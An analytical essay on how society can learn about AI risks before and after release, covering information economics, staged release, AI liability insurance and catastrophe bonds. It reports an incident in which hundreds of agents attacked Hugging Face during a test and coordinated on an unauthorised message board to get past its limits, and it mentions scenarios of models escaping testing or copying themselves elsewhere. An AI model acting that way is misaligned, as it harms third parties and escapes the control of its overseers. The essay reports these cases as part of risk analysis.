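The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that earlier accounts of the attack had involved one or two agents. METR, a research institute that measures what AI systems can do, found that about 700 had attacked the company over six days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board to work out how to get past the hacking test.

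This is good evidence that a leading developer did not know how its own agents would behave, and that the public learned the scale of their actions only weeks later. A single incident can't establish how often tests fail. It also partly supports testing, because OpenAI discovered the behaviour during a test rather than through its customers.

But testing can do harm, as it did to Hugging Face, and the value-of-information example left this out. Suppose one in ten dangerous models causes the full $3,000 million loss during the test. If the test still catches 80% of the rest, its value falls from $55.5 million to $43.5 million. The test would still be worth running, though the developer would have good reason to spend money on making it more secure.

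### News that arrives before the contract

Learning first can also make a risk impossible to insure, for the same reason that nobody will insure a house that is already on fire. Hirshleifer illustrated this in 1971 with a community that grows corn and can trade claims on the harvest, but can't change what it plants. If someone announces next year's weather before trading begins, people whose land suits that weather become richer and the others become poorer, but the total harvest doesn't change. Nobody knows beforehand whether they will gain or lose, so people who dislike risk would pay the forecaster to keep quiet until they had traded.

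Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, although *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices* (Hatchondo, 2005) credits Jacques Drèze with noticing it first.

Suppose two AI developers face the same problem. Each has $100 million, and they use different training methods. Experts know that one of the methods has a flaw that will cost its user $80 million in compensation, but they think each is equally likely to be the flawed one. If the developers agreed to split the cost, each would be certain to end up with $60 million.

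If a study identifies the bad method before the developers sign, one has $100 million and no reason to share it, and the other has $20 million. The average is still $60 million. But if the value of money to each developer rises with the logarithm of the amount, as Hirshleifer assumed in his numerical example, an even chance of $100 million or $20 million is worth the same as a guaranteed $45 million. Each developer would therefore pay up to about $15 million to delay the study until after they had signed.

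The developers can avoid this problem by signing the agreement before the study is done. The study then leaves neither of them worse off, and it may help both. If the flawed method can be repaired for $20 million, they split that cost instead and end up with $90 million each.

Hirshleifer recognised that his conclusion changes when people can act on the news. Even without a contract, both developers would want the study if a repair cost less than $64 million, because the saving would outweigh the lost insurance. His result is therefore a strong argument against learning early only if people can't do much with what they learn. It also matters little for a catastrophe too large for anyone to insure, because there is no insurance to lose.

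Genetic testing has the same problem. Hatchondo cites a survey of people whose relatives had a form of breast and ovarian cancer linked to the BRCA1 gene. Of those interviewed, 57% declined a free test, and the possible loss of health insurance was among their reasons.

The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed that people buy "genetic insurance" before taking a genetic test. The policy would pay out if the result was bad, and *Time for Genetic Insurance* (Tabarrok, 2003) suggests that the money might also allow for a shorter working life. Buyers don't yet know which genes they have, so the lucky ones are willing to share the cost with the unlucky.

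A developer could do something similar before a safety test. Suppose it would keep the whole $100 million gain from releasing a model, and it buys a policy that pays $80 million if the model fails the test. In the earlier example 13.5% of models fail, so the fair premium is $10.8 million. The developer would have less reason to choose an easy test or hide a bad result. Like a deductible, the uninsured $20 million still gives it a reason to make the model safer. The insurer would have to watch for developers that deliberately failed a model they expected to sell badly.

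Contracting first works only if the parties are about equally ignorant when they sign. Otherwise adverse selection returns, because a developer that has doubts about its method will be more eager to share the cost. Insurers guard against this by inspecting before they quote a price. This is the reverse of Hirshleifer's remedy, and it leaves a customer without cover if the inspection finds a fault that neither side knew about.

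### What only use can reveal

Tran points out that some harms arise only when people use a system in the real world. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2025) finds that if regulators can learn about harms only from real use, society should generally adopt AI faster. It would get the benefits and discover the harms sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if society can reverse it. Gans's conclusion is close to Howell's view that society has to learn from harms as they occur.

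Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use. In these cases a developer that waits learns little. But the argument doesn't require releasing a model to everyone at once. Gans (2024) himself recommended small-scale experiments in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, to reveal harms early enough to limit the damage.

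A staged release applies this idea to a single model. Suppose laboratory tests are useless, so the developer first releases the model to 1% of its users. If the model is dangerous, it does 1% of the damage that a full release would do, or $30 million, and the developer notices and withdraws it. If it is safe, the developer releases it to everyone. The expected result is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 30, or $93.5 million, which is almost as good as the result with perfect knowledge.

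That figure depends on the small release revealing the danger. If it reveals only half of the dangerous models, the expected result falls to about $19 million. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 each month has about a 10% chance of appearing in a month's trial with 1,000 users, and a 95% chance with 30,000 users. A larger trial doesn't help with harms that take years to appear, such as damage to education, so the developer or the regulator has to wait for those.

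Koh and Sanguanmoo combine the two ways of learning, from use and from the passage of time. They propose an adaptive speed limit, under which a regulator caps how far a firm can expand a technology in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives. They assume the firm may know more than the regulator and may not bear all of the harm. The cap stops the firm from expanding recklessly, but the firm can still go slower if it privately learns something worrying. In their model, going slower than the cap allows never leaves society worse off.

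They prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the firm might learn and a wide range of motives. It is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later if nothing bound it to do so. But the regulator sets the cap by working out what it would do if it controlled the technology itself, which requires a starting probability that the technology is harmful. If it starts with 1% when the right figure is 20%, it may set the first caps much too high. It can correct them as evidence arrives, but their model assumes that nobody can reverse an expansion. This assumption is too pessimistic for an AI model that a developer runs on its own computers and can withdraw, but it fits one that anybody can download.

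Safety researchers face a similar choice about timing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares a pause for safety research now with an equally long pause later. Research on today's models may be less useful once models have changed. Suppose half of the knowledge survives each step in capability. A pause now that produces 10 units of knowledge will leave only 2.5 after two steps, while a pause then would provide all 10, or more if stronger models made the research more productive. But waiting leaves people with less protection from the models released in between. If research is equally productive at every stage and its results keep their full value, the earlier pause is better.

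A staged release gives no protection against a harm that occurs in full the first time. If even a few users of a dangerous model could cause the whole $3,000 million loss, releasing it to 1% of users is worth −$55 million, the same as releasing it to everyone. The developer then has to rely on what it can learn before release, but tests can also cause damage, as the one with OpenAI's agents did. The developer can run the test in stages too, starting with a handful of agents and adding more only after examining what the first ones did.

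## The view that insurers can produce the missing knowledge

A developer that tests its own model has some reason to choose an easy test, because it loses money if the model fails the test. An insurer that would have to pay for the model's mistakes has a reason to test it more rigorously. Some insurers and academics therefore argue that insuring a risk can also be a way to learn about it. On this view, the insurer examines the model before quoting a price, monitors it during the policy, and investigates any claim to set a better price next time.

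Insurers have helped produce knowledge about a new technology's risks before. In 1894, American property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories to study the fire hazards of electrical equipment, which few people then understood. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers came to use the laboratory's mark to decide whether to cover a product, and building codes later required certified equipment. But insurance can also make customers careless, so the argument depends on whether insurers' safety work reduces risk more than this carelessness increases it.

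### When cover makes an industry safer

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out the conditions under which Trout expects insurance to reduce harm. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would probably gain from the law he proposes, but he finished the research before joining and other organisations funded it.

He first imagines an industry in which every firm already takes the right amount of care, meaning that another dollar spent on safety would prevent less than a dollar of harm. Insurance could only make this industry more dangerous because of moral hazard. Real firms often take too little care even without insurance, and an insurer can correct some of the causes. In Trout's framework, insurance reduces harm if these corrections outweigh the carelessness it encourages.

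He finds several such reasons among frontier developers. They can't pay for the largest disasters they might cause, they are racing for market share, and the developer most willing to race is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. They also spend too little on safety research because their rivals share the benefits. Suppose a study would cost $30 million and save each of five developers $10 million in expected losses. No developer would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered all five would expect to save $50 million in claims, so it would have a reason to fund the study.

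Trout expects insurance to help most with disasters that harm people who aren't the AI company's customers. Customers can stop buying a dangerous product, which already gives the company a reason to improve it, but other people can't apply that pressure. One of his examples, published in December 2025, was a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

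Insurers work harder to prevent losses when they could lose more on a single customer. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. An insurer with $2 billion at stake on one developer can't wait for claims to show how risky that customer is, as it could if it sold thousands of small policies.

Studies of pollution insurance fit this account fairly well. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made firms more careless or improved their behaviour only slightly, while insurance against catastrophic risks, such as leaking storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm. Studies of car insurance are mixed. One found strong evidence that cover made drivers less careful. Another found that drivers who let insurers monitor them for a possible discount were already safer than average, and became 30% safer while monitored.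 Monitoring a driver is much easier than monitoring an AI developer, because insurers know what bad driving looks like.

### The mandate Trout prefers

Trout expects that without government action, developers will buy too little catastrophe cover and insurers will offer too little. He compares two laws that would require companies to buy insurance.

| | Mandate Trout rejects | Mandate Trout prefers |
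|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many AI developers and firms that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms | A wide range, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | Insurers may not exclude threats such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure |
| Who may insure | Almost any insurer, including a developer's own subsidiary | Independent insurers with a high financial rating |

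Under the broad mandate, insurers would compete for customers, do little research beforehand and wait for claims. The largest developers would buy cover from pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, and so would get no independent scrutiny from their insurers.

A different problem with the narrow mandate is that insurers may refuse to sell the cover. Trout gathered from insurers that a policy with a limit of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6–10% of the limit, compared with 0.05–0.5% for a typical cyber policy. He expects the market to fail above about $500 million. If an insurer did offer $2 billion of cover at 10%, it would collect $200 million a year and break even, before expenses, if it paid the full limit once every ten years. Such a high price probably reflects the insurer's ignorance more than any evidence that disasters are that frequent.

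Trout proposes that the developers form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. It could borrow engineers from its members, who have most of the relevant expertise. If the developers refused to form one, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly, at a higher price. Trout finds that nearly all prominent cases of insurers acting successfully as regulators involve mutuals. He also gives the example of American Nuclear Insurers, which is owned by investors but covers only the nuclear industry. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on what it finds.

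Anthropic could pay $2 billion out of its cash, and a $500 billion disaster would bankrupt it with or without a $2 billion policy. Most of the policy's benefit would therefore have to come from the insurer's inspections and research, which a government could instead require directly. Trout and colleagues reply that auditors lose little if they are wrong, whereas an insurer that misjudges a risk has to pay the claims.

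That reply is weaker for a mutual insurer, because the companies it inspects own it. But each member would pay for the others' accidents. If five developers shared losses equally, a $2 billion claim against one would cost each of the other four $400 million, so they would want to know whether it was being careless.

### Pricing a policy from tests

An insurer that wants to cover a developer's customers, the firms that build AI into their own products, also needs a price. Past claims are a poor guide because the systems change so quickly. In their blueprint of July 2026, Trout and colleagues propose basing the price partly on tests of the customer's own system. One of them, Lukasz Szpruch of the University of Edinburgh, had already co-written *Insuring AI* (2025), on using insurance to encourage safe deployment. Their formula is:

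Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms are the average cost of a claim, the chance of a claim per use of the system, and the number of uses. Multiplied together, they give the expected loss. The other three terms adjust this figure for the system's design, the industry that uses it, and the chance that many customers will claim at once.

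Suppose a retailer wants cover for an AI agent that handles refunds. The insurer might proceed as follows:

1. It estimates severity from similar claims over mistakes by human staff, and arrives at $5,000 per claim.
2. It runs 10,000 simulated conversations that resemble real ones. The agent makes a false promise in 20 of them, or 0.2%.
3. It assumes that one false promise in 100 leads to a claim, so the chance of a claim is 0.002% per conversation.
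4. It learns from the retailer's records that the agent handles 500,000 conversations a year. It can therefore expect ten claims, costing $50,000.
5. It multiplies this by 0.8 because a person approves large refunds, by 1 because retail is an average risk, and by 1.25 for accumulation. The result is still $50,000.
6. It divides by 0.8 to leave a profit margin of 20%, which gives a premium of $62,500.

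The test measures how often the agent makes mistakes, but the insurer also has to know how often mistakes lead to claims. If one false promise in 20 led to a claim, the premium would have to be $312,500. The insurer can learn this proportion only from real claims. Claims against older chatbots may be a fair guide, since customers probably complain about a false promise whichever model made it.

Rare failures are harder to price. If the agent never reveals customers' card details in 10,000 ordinary conversations, the insurer can be 95% confident only that the rate of leaks is below about three in 10,000. That rate would still allow 150 leaks a year. Trout and colleagues would also use red teaming, in which experts deliberately try to make the system fail, to find out how bad a failure could be. But the experts are searching for weaknesses, so their success rate doesn't show how often failures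 will happen in ordinary use. The insurer may know the size of the worst loss without knowing its probability, and it would need a policy limit for the reason Gen Re gave.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to encourage or require regular tests, which some AI safety standards already call for every quarter. Customers could reduce their premiums by fixing the faults that tests reveal. Trout and colleagues also want the companies that supply the underlying models to report how much each customer uses those models, much as a device in a lorry reports its mileage to a motor insurer. Nuclear insurers vary their premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security.

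### The policies on sale

Existing AI policies are more modest than the blueprint. Some add AI cover to another policy, often with a sub-limit. Others are separate policies, with limits of up to $50 million, that cover losses from problems such as hallucinations, leaked data, copyright infringement and damage to a firm's reputation. Trout and colleagues describe current policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow.

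Some insurers sell a simpler product, similar to a warranty, that could suit drift, one of the risks Munich Re covers. For example, a bank might buy a model that catches 95% of fraudulent payments, with a policy that pays out if the figure falls below 90% during the year. Both sides can measure whether this has happened, and the insurer can test the model on past payments before setting a price. The bank still has basis risk, because a fall from 95% to 91% would cost it money without triggering a payout.

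Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying foundation model, including hallucinations, because three providers supply more than 80% of deployments. The retailer's policy would then cover a false promise caused by the retailer's own badly written instructions, but not one the model invented. To tell the two apart, an insurer would need detailed records of what the agent did, and even then it may be impossible, since the same mistake can have both causes.

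The exclusion protects the insurer from a fault that could affect thousands of customers at once, but it also removes the insurer's reason to study that fault. Insurers that followed this advice would learn a lot about how retailers and banks set up their AI agents and much less about the models all those agents depend on. Trout's mandate for frontier developers would give another insurer a reason to study the models.

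### Fewer incidents per use, but worse ones

How often people use AI matters for interpreting the record of AI incidents as well as for pricing. Trout and colleagues report an analysis by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company that compared an index of frontier AI incidents with an index of use. The analysis drew on incident databases, lawsuits, companies' disclosures, message counts and business spending on AI.

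From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and use by roughly 350%. Over two years, incidents therefore rose about fourfold and use about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues think this reflects both more reliable models and users who have learned where the models work well.

They warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period to support strong conclusions. Each index also combines very different things. For example, the ratio would fall if people used AI for many more trivial tasks, even if the models were no safer at serious ones.

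They also think that the worst incidents are becoming more expensive. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google over false claims in Google's AI search results, which had allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. If the average cost of an incident rose fivefold while the number of incidents per use fell by 80%, the expected loss per use would stay the same. An insurer could therefore see fewer incidents per use and still have no reason to lower its prices.

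### Writing down catastrophes before they happen

Tests usually find the kinds of failure that somebody thought to look for, and insurance claims show only what has already gone wrong. Carpenter and colleagues propose a method called dark speculation for assessing disasters that have not happened. One group writes detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters estimates how likely each one is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers then combine the estimates, and the groups repeat the process.

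They were inspired by a request the US government makes under its terrorism insurance programme. In 2024 it asked insurers to imagine that a car bomb had scattered radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It gave the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind, and asked for estimates of property damage, lost business and claims by injured workers. An insurer can learn from the exercise that it covers too many offices downwind of the same corner. It can correct that without knowing how likely such an attack is, which the exercise can't establish.

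Carpenter and colleagues begin with a standard model of insurance losses:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here X(t) is the total loss by time t, N(t) is the number of catastrophes by then, and each Z is the cost of one catastrophe. In the simplest version, catastrophes happen independently at a steady average rate, so the expected loss per year is that rate multiplied by the average cost. To use the model, an analyst has to know what kinds of catastrophe are possible. Carpenter and colleagues divide them into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that no one has imagined.

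Suppose the only kind of AI disaster so far costs $100 million and happens once in ten years. Based on history alone, the expected loss is $10 million a year. A group of writers then imagines an outage that would cost $5 billion, and underwriters correctly expect it once in 100 years. This adds $50 million a year, raising the estimate to $60 million. If there is also a $100 billion disaster that happens once in 1,000 years and that nobody has thought of, the true figure is $160 million. The exercise brings the estimate closer to the true figure, but insurers can't tell from it how much is still missing.

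Carpenter and colleagues show that, in their model and under what they call reasonable assumptions about the cost of producing and assessing scenarios, the process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than history alone. But an imagined disaster improves the estimate only if the underwriters' figures are roughly right. If they expected the $5 billion outage once in ten years, the estimate would be $510 million, which is further from the truth than the original $10 million. As with Gen Re's shared attack, decades could pass before any claims exposed the mistake.

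They also favour keeping the writers and underwriters independent of each other, studying several kinds of risk in parallel, and describing in detail what causes each disaster and what might limit it. Independence probably helps because people who have written a frightening story may overestimate how likely it is.

Describing a disaster step by step can reduce exaggerated fears by showing how much would have to go wrong. If a disaster needs four unlikely steps, and each has a 1 in 10 chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all four is 1 in 10,000. But if each step really has a 1 in 3 chance, the chance of all four is 1 in 81. Modest errors about the steps can therefore produce a very large error in the estimate for the whole disaster.

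A scenario is most useful if somebody can investigate it. If it involves an AI agent copying itself to another company's computers, for example, a developer can test whether its agents can do this. The underwriters then have evidence about at least one step instead of a guess. Imagining a danger can also persuade insurers to act without any estimate of its probability. Trout points out that in the 1990s, publicity about the millennium bug, a fault in how computers stored dates, led insurers both to exclude the risk and to press customers to repair their systems.

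### What cyber insurers learned

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, think liability insurers probably won't price AI risks "in ways that encourage firms to reduce those risks" (quoted in Trout (2026), *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*). Their main evidence is cyber insurance, which has existed for several decades. Insurers hoped it would teach them which security measures worked and let them reward customers who used those measures.

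For years, cyber insurers relied on an annual questionnaire, which customers often answered wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. Trout cites Schwarcz and Wolff as saying that premiums depend heavily on easily checked facts, such as a company's size and industry. A firm that improves its security in ways the insurer can't see may get no discount.

Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose an insurer spends $20,000 improving a customer's security, which reduces expected claims by $15,000 a year. If the customer stays for three years, the insurer gains $25,000. If the customer leaves for a cheaper rival after one year, the insurer loses $5,000 and the rival gets a safer customer for nothing. For the same reason, insurers kept their records of attacks to themselves. Large cyber insurers did not form a partnership to pool their data until 2021.

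Cyber policies also pay for only 28% of a policyholder's losses in an average breach, according to Trout and colleagues. An insurer paying that share saves 28 cents for every dollar of loss it prevents, so it has much less reason to prevent losses than a firm that bore the whole cost.

The most troubling criticism is that insurers sometimes suppressed knowledge. After a breach, a liability insurer may provide lawyers for its customer. Trout accepts that these lawyers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because a written report could be used in court as evidence of negligence. Although this reduces the customer's risk of losing a lawsuit, it also makes the same kind of attack more likely to happen again.

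Insurers did learn some things. They came to agree that customers should use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and software that watches for attacks on individual computers. They now also scan customers' systems continuously, with help from the cloud companies that host them. But ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, before these requirements had spread widely. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have limited the damage by imposing them much earlier.

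Trout and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that cyber insurers can reduce losses. The first is the share of premiums that the 20 largest American groups paid out in claims and related legal costs. Over eight years, the best-performing quarter of groups had a share that was on average 29% lower than the market's. The gap between the best and worst quarters of groups grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks increased. The second is a survey of German businesses, in which losses among those with insurance rose by about 70% over four years, compared with about 250% across the economy.

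Neither result shows that insurance made anyone more secure. An insurer can pay out less by choosing safer customers, charging more or excluding more losses, and firms that buy cyber insurance may already take more care than those that don't. A better test would follow similar firms over time, only some of which had to adopt an insurer's security rules.

Insurers may be repeating some of these mistakes with AI. Nearly half of the underwriters in a survey at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risks adequately. But in a separate survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different firms, and good underwriters avoid the worst customers, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap.

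### Replies to the sceptics

Trout concedes that insurers will struggle to compare developers' safety. He says they can still require particular precautions, such as protection against hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent, and refuse to insure a developer that lacks them. Even a crude premium based on the scale of a developer's operations would discourage it from expanding too fast, because doubling its operations would roughly double the premium. But such a premium would slow a careful developer as much as a careless one, and would give neither a reason to learn more about its model.

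Trout would address the problem of lawyers by changing the law. Under a negligence rule, a company owes damages only if it took too little care, and courts often judge this by what other companies do. An insurer that covers a whole industry might therefore prefer low safety standards, because a higher standard would make more of its customers negligent. If developers had to pay for catastrophes whether or not they were at fault, hiding a report on the cause would no longer help them avoid liability. He also wants laws that make companies disclose incidents, since similar laws made it harder for firms to hide data breaches.

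The history of workplace accidents offers some support for this view. According to Trout, insurers began to inspect factories and improve safety after American laws in the 1910s made employers responsible for injuries, and injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945. Insurers were not responsible for the whole fall, since machinery and working practices were also changing for other reasons.

Trout and colleagues cite anaesthesia as an example of insurers sharing knowledge. After premiums rose in the 1970s, malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began to study confidential claims together and work out safer methods. Doctors who adopted these methods received discounts of 15–25%, and by the 1990s the death rate among patients had fallen to 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the rate two decades earlier. This is one of the best examples of insurers producing knowledge, but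 they needed a large number of real injuries to study. They were also studying risks to a human body that did not change, whereas a developer may replace an AI model within months.

Trout and colleagues argue that rapid change could encourage insurers to share data about AI, because an insurer gains little by hoarding records that will soon be out of date. Figures on how often models hallucinate are also less sensitive than records of cyber-attacks, since they don't help criminals. But if the records go out of date within months, much of what insurers learn from them may too, and insurers will have to keep paying for new tests.

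Nuclear power is a closer comparison for catastrophes, because insurers had almost no accidents to learn from. Trout and colleagues report that insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report from the same period estimated one in 20,000. With 95 reactors, the insurers' estimate implies an incident about every four years, and the government's implies one about every 210 years. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was roughly the right size. Having money at stake may have made the insurers more realistic, but they have a reason to overestimate risk anyway, so one high estimate that proved roughly right is limited evidence that they knew more.

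A government that relied on insurers might also fail to build its own expertise on AI. Trout considers this a reasonable worry but notes that public regulators can adopt what insurers discover, as they did when American insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags.

Insurers also have little reason to study harms for which nobody will make their customers pay. Trout accepts that insurance works badly for harms that are spread thinly over many people, have no clear cause or appear long after the event. Workers who breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later, when higher premiums could no longer change their employers' past behaviour. If chatbots gradually made students worse at reasoning, a student would struggle to prove which company was responsible, and an insurer that expected no claims would have no financial reason to find out whether it was happening.

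## The view that capital markets can carry and price the risk

Insurers have too little capital for the largest losses that AI might cause, but investors in shares and bonds have much more. A loss of $100 billion would badly hurt the insurance industry, but the American stock market, which is worth tens of trillions of dollars, gains or loses more than that on many ordinary days. Some writers therefore want to sell AI risk directly to investors. They also hope that trading would set a price for the risk that indicates how likely a disaster is.

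### A catastrophe bond for AI developers

Investors in a catastrophe bond lose some or all of their money if a defined catastrophe occurs. Insurers have used such bonds since the 1990s, mostly against hurricanes and earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026), an article in the online publication AI Frontiers, proposes catastrophe bonds for frontier AI. Weil teaches law at the University of Houston. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk and would probably gain business if developers issued such bonds.

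In their scheme, the AI developer is the sponsor, or buyer of the protection. It sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that holds the investors' money in safe assets as collateral. The developer pays the investors a regular coupon, much as a policyholder pays a premium. If the event described in the bond (the trigger) happens, the vehicle releases some or all of the collateral to pay for the harm. If it doesn't, the investors get their money back when the bond ends.

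Suppose a developer sponsors a one-year bond for $200 million with a spread of 8%. The spread is the part of the return that the developer pays, on top of the interest that the collateral earns. If the collateral earns 4%, the year could end in these ways:

| | No trigger | Trigger takes half | Trigger takes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread paid by the developer | $16 million | $16 million | $16 million |
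| Interest on the collateral | $8 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| Money released for the harm | None | $100 million | $200 million |
| Total returned to investors | $224 million | $124 million | $24 million |
| Investors' gain or loss | +$24 million | −$76 million | −$176 million |

The $200 million is in the vehicle before anything goes wrong, so victims would not have to worry that the disaster had bankrupted the developer or its insurer. This is a real advantage over an ordinary promise to pay.

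Reti and Weil suggest that a frontier developer could afford about $10 million a year. Five developers would together pay $50 million a year, enough to support $350–500 million of collateral at the coupons they expect. They think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years if regulators made the bonds compulsory or investors became more confident. The initial collateral would be small for a catastrophe, given that Merck's NotPetya claim alone was about $1.4 billion.

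### Why an 8% spread is not an 8% risk

An 8% spread would let investors break even, compared with holding the safe assets themselves, if the bond lost 8% of its principal in an average year. They want more than that because they could lose everything in a bad year. On past catastrophe bonds, the spread has been roughly two to five times the expected loss, according to market data that Reti and Weil cite. An 8% spread therefore suggests an expected loss of between 1.6% and 4%. At an expected loss of 2%, the developer would pay $16 million a year for cover that returned $4 million on average.

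The expected loss also differs from the chance of a trigger, because a trigger may take only part of the principal. If triggers took half of the principal on average, an expected loss of 2% would mean a 4% chance of a trigger.

For AI, Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% and a coupon of 10–14%. The coupon is the expected loss plus a premium of four to six times that amount, so investors would receive five to seven times what they expected to lose, more than on most past bonds. This allows for ignorance, but perhaps not enough. Reti and Weil concede that the true probability is highly uncertain, and if the expected loss were 10%, a 10% coupon would leave investors with no reward for the risk.

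A rise in the spread is also hard to interpret, because investors often demand more for every kind of catastrophe bond after a bad hurricane season, when they have less money left. Comparing developers would be more useful. If two developers sold bonds with the same trigger and end date, one at a spread of 8% and the other at 12%, a hurricane would push up both spreads but would not explain the gap. Even so, investors might be charging the second developer more because it is more secretive rather than more dangerous.

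### Using the coupon to reward safety

Reti and Weil care about preventing catastrophes at least as much as about compensating victims. They would add a surcharge to the coupon each developer pays, based on the developer's score on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of its safety practices. A developer with a better score would pay less, as a borrower with a good credit rating does. To attract investors, developers would also have to publish measures of risk and let outsiders audit them.

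Suppose the surcharge on the $200 million bond ranged from nothing to 4%. The safest developer would pay $8 million a year less than the least safe. That would fund a better-sealed test environment, but it would hardly persuade a company with more than $100 billion in cash to delay a profitable model. Either the bonds would need to be much larger, or most of the pressure to delay would have to come from the audits. Regulators could strengthen the incentive by requiring a minimum amount of bond cover before they licensed a developer, as Reti and Weil also suggest.

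Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026), in *AI Risk Bonds*, propose a similar instrument for today's AI systems, with yields that rise with the risk. They would let each developer write its own trigger, and expect investors to demand a higher yield if the trigger is too narrow or vague. They may be right about vagueness, because a vague trigger could lead to a lawsuit, but they seem wrong about narrowness. Investors lose money when the trigger is met, so a trigger that almost nothing could meet makes the bond safer for them and should lower the yield. A narrow trigger would hurt the victims, who have no part in setting the price.

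Another drawback of AI bonds for investors is that an AI disaster would probably hit AI shares on the same day. Hurricane bonds diversify a portfolio because hurricanes have little to do with share prices. Reti and Weil answer that investors could buy the AI bond and bet against technology shares. Someone with $10 million in the bond would earn a spread of $800,000 a year. If AI shares fell by 40% in a disaster, a $25 million bet against them would gain the $10 million that the bond lost. But if there was no disaster and the shares rose by 10%, the bet would lose $2.5 million, about three times the spread.

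### The cost of assessing the risk

In their blueprint for AI insurance, Trout and colleagues list catastrophe bonds as one of four possible ways to cover AI catastrophes, but they doubt that the bond market alone can reveal the odds. The bonds are complicated, and frontier developers know far more about their models than investors do. Someone still has to do an expensive risk assessment before a bond can be sold, so the bonds can't replace safety standards, underwriting and audits.

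They also point out that bond cover is expensive because every dollar of it needs a dollar of collateral. An insurer can use the same $200 million to back several unrelated risks, but the vehicle that issues a bond must keep its $200 million for one event.

Reti and Weil's article already contains much of a reply. Investors would rely on an index instead of assessing each model from scratch. The index would be based on the work of bodies that already test models for dangerous abilities, such as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute. The first bonds would be modest while the methods improved. Every investor could also use a public rating, whereas insurers tend to keep their findings to themselves. Weil is also listed as an author of the blueprint, although its listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

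On this reply, the bond is a way to pay for expertise and use it, which is a more modest claim than that the market will produce expertise. The size of the bond also matters. A $5 million assessment would add 2.5 percentage points to the yearly cost of a $200 million bond, more than the expected loss that Reti and Weil assume, but only a quarter of a point to the cost of a $2 billion bond. A small market may therefore stay small because the assessments cost too much.

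They add that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers had assumed. That is possible, but investors might also stay away because they couldn't understand the trigger, or because nobody could tell them whether the expected loss was 0.2% or 10%.

### Pandemic bonds and the choice of trigger

Reti and Weil describe three possible triggers for the bond. It could pay when a court awards damages, which would match the harm closely but might take years. It could pay when a specified, measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources. Payment would then be quick but might not match the harm. Or it could pay when AI losses across the industry pass a threshold, which avoids arguments about which company was to blame but weakens each company's reason to be careful. They suggest combining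 the first two, with the money going into escrow after the measured event and to the victims once a court has confirmed liability.

The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how much the details of a contract matter. In June 2017 the bank sold $320 million of bonds, and $105 million of similar contracts called swaps, to help poor countries respond to outbreaks. Investors received 6.5 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate on the safer class of bonds, worth $225 million, and 11.1 points above it on the riskier class, worth $95 million. The terms made payouts depend on the number of deaths, the growth of the outbreak and its spread between countries, and allowed none in the first 12 weeks.

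An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing because the terms also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but the outbreak did not meet the terms until the end of March. The bonds and swaps together paid about $196 million, shared among 64 of the world's poorest countries. Investors in the riskier class lost everything, and those in the safer class lost about a sixth. The World Bank did not sell a second series.

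The bonds worked in the narrow sense that investors lost their money and poor countries received it, but the delay came when early spending would have helped most. Each condition in the terms kept investors from paying for a small outbreak, and so kept the coupon down. Anyone who writes a trigger for AI faces the same tradeoff. A sponsor could make its bond cheaper by requiring damage in several countries, but the bond would then pay nothing for a disaster confined to one.

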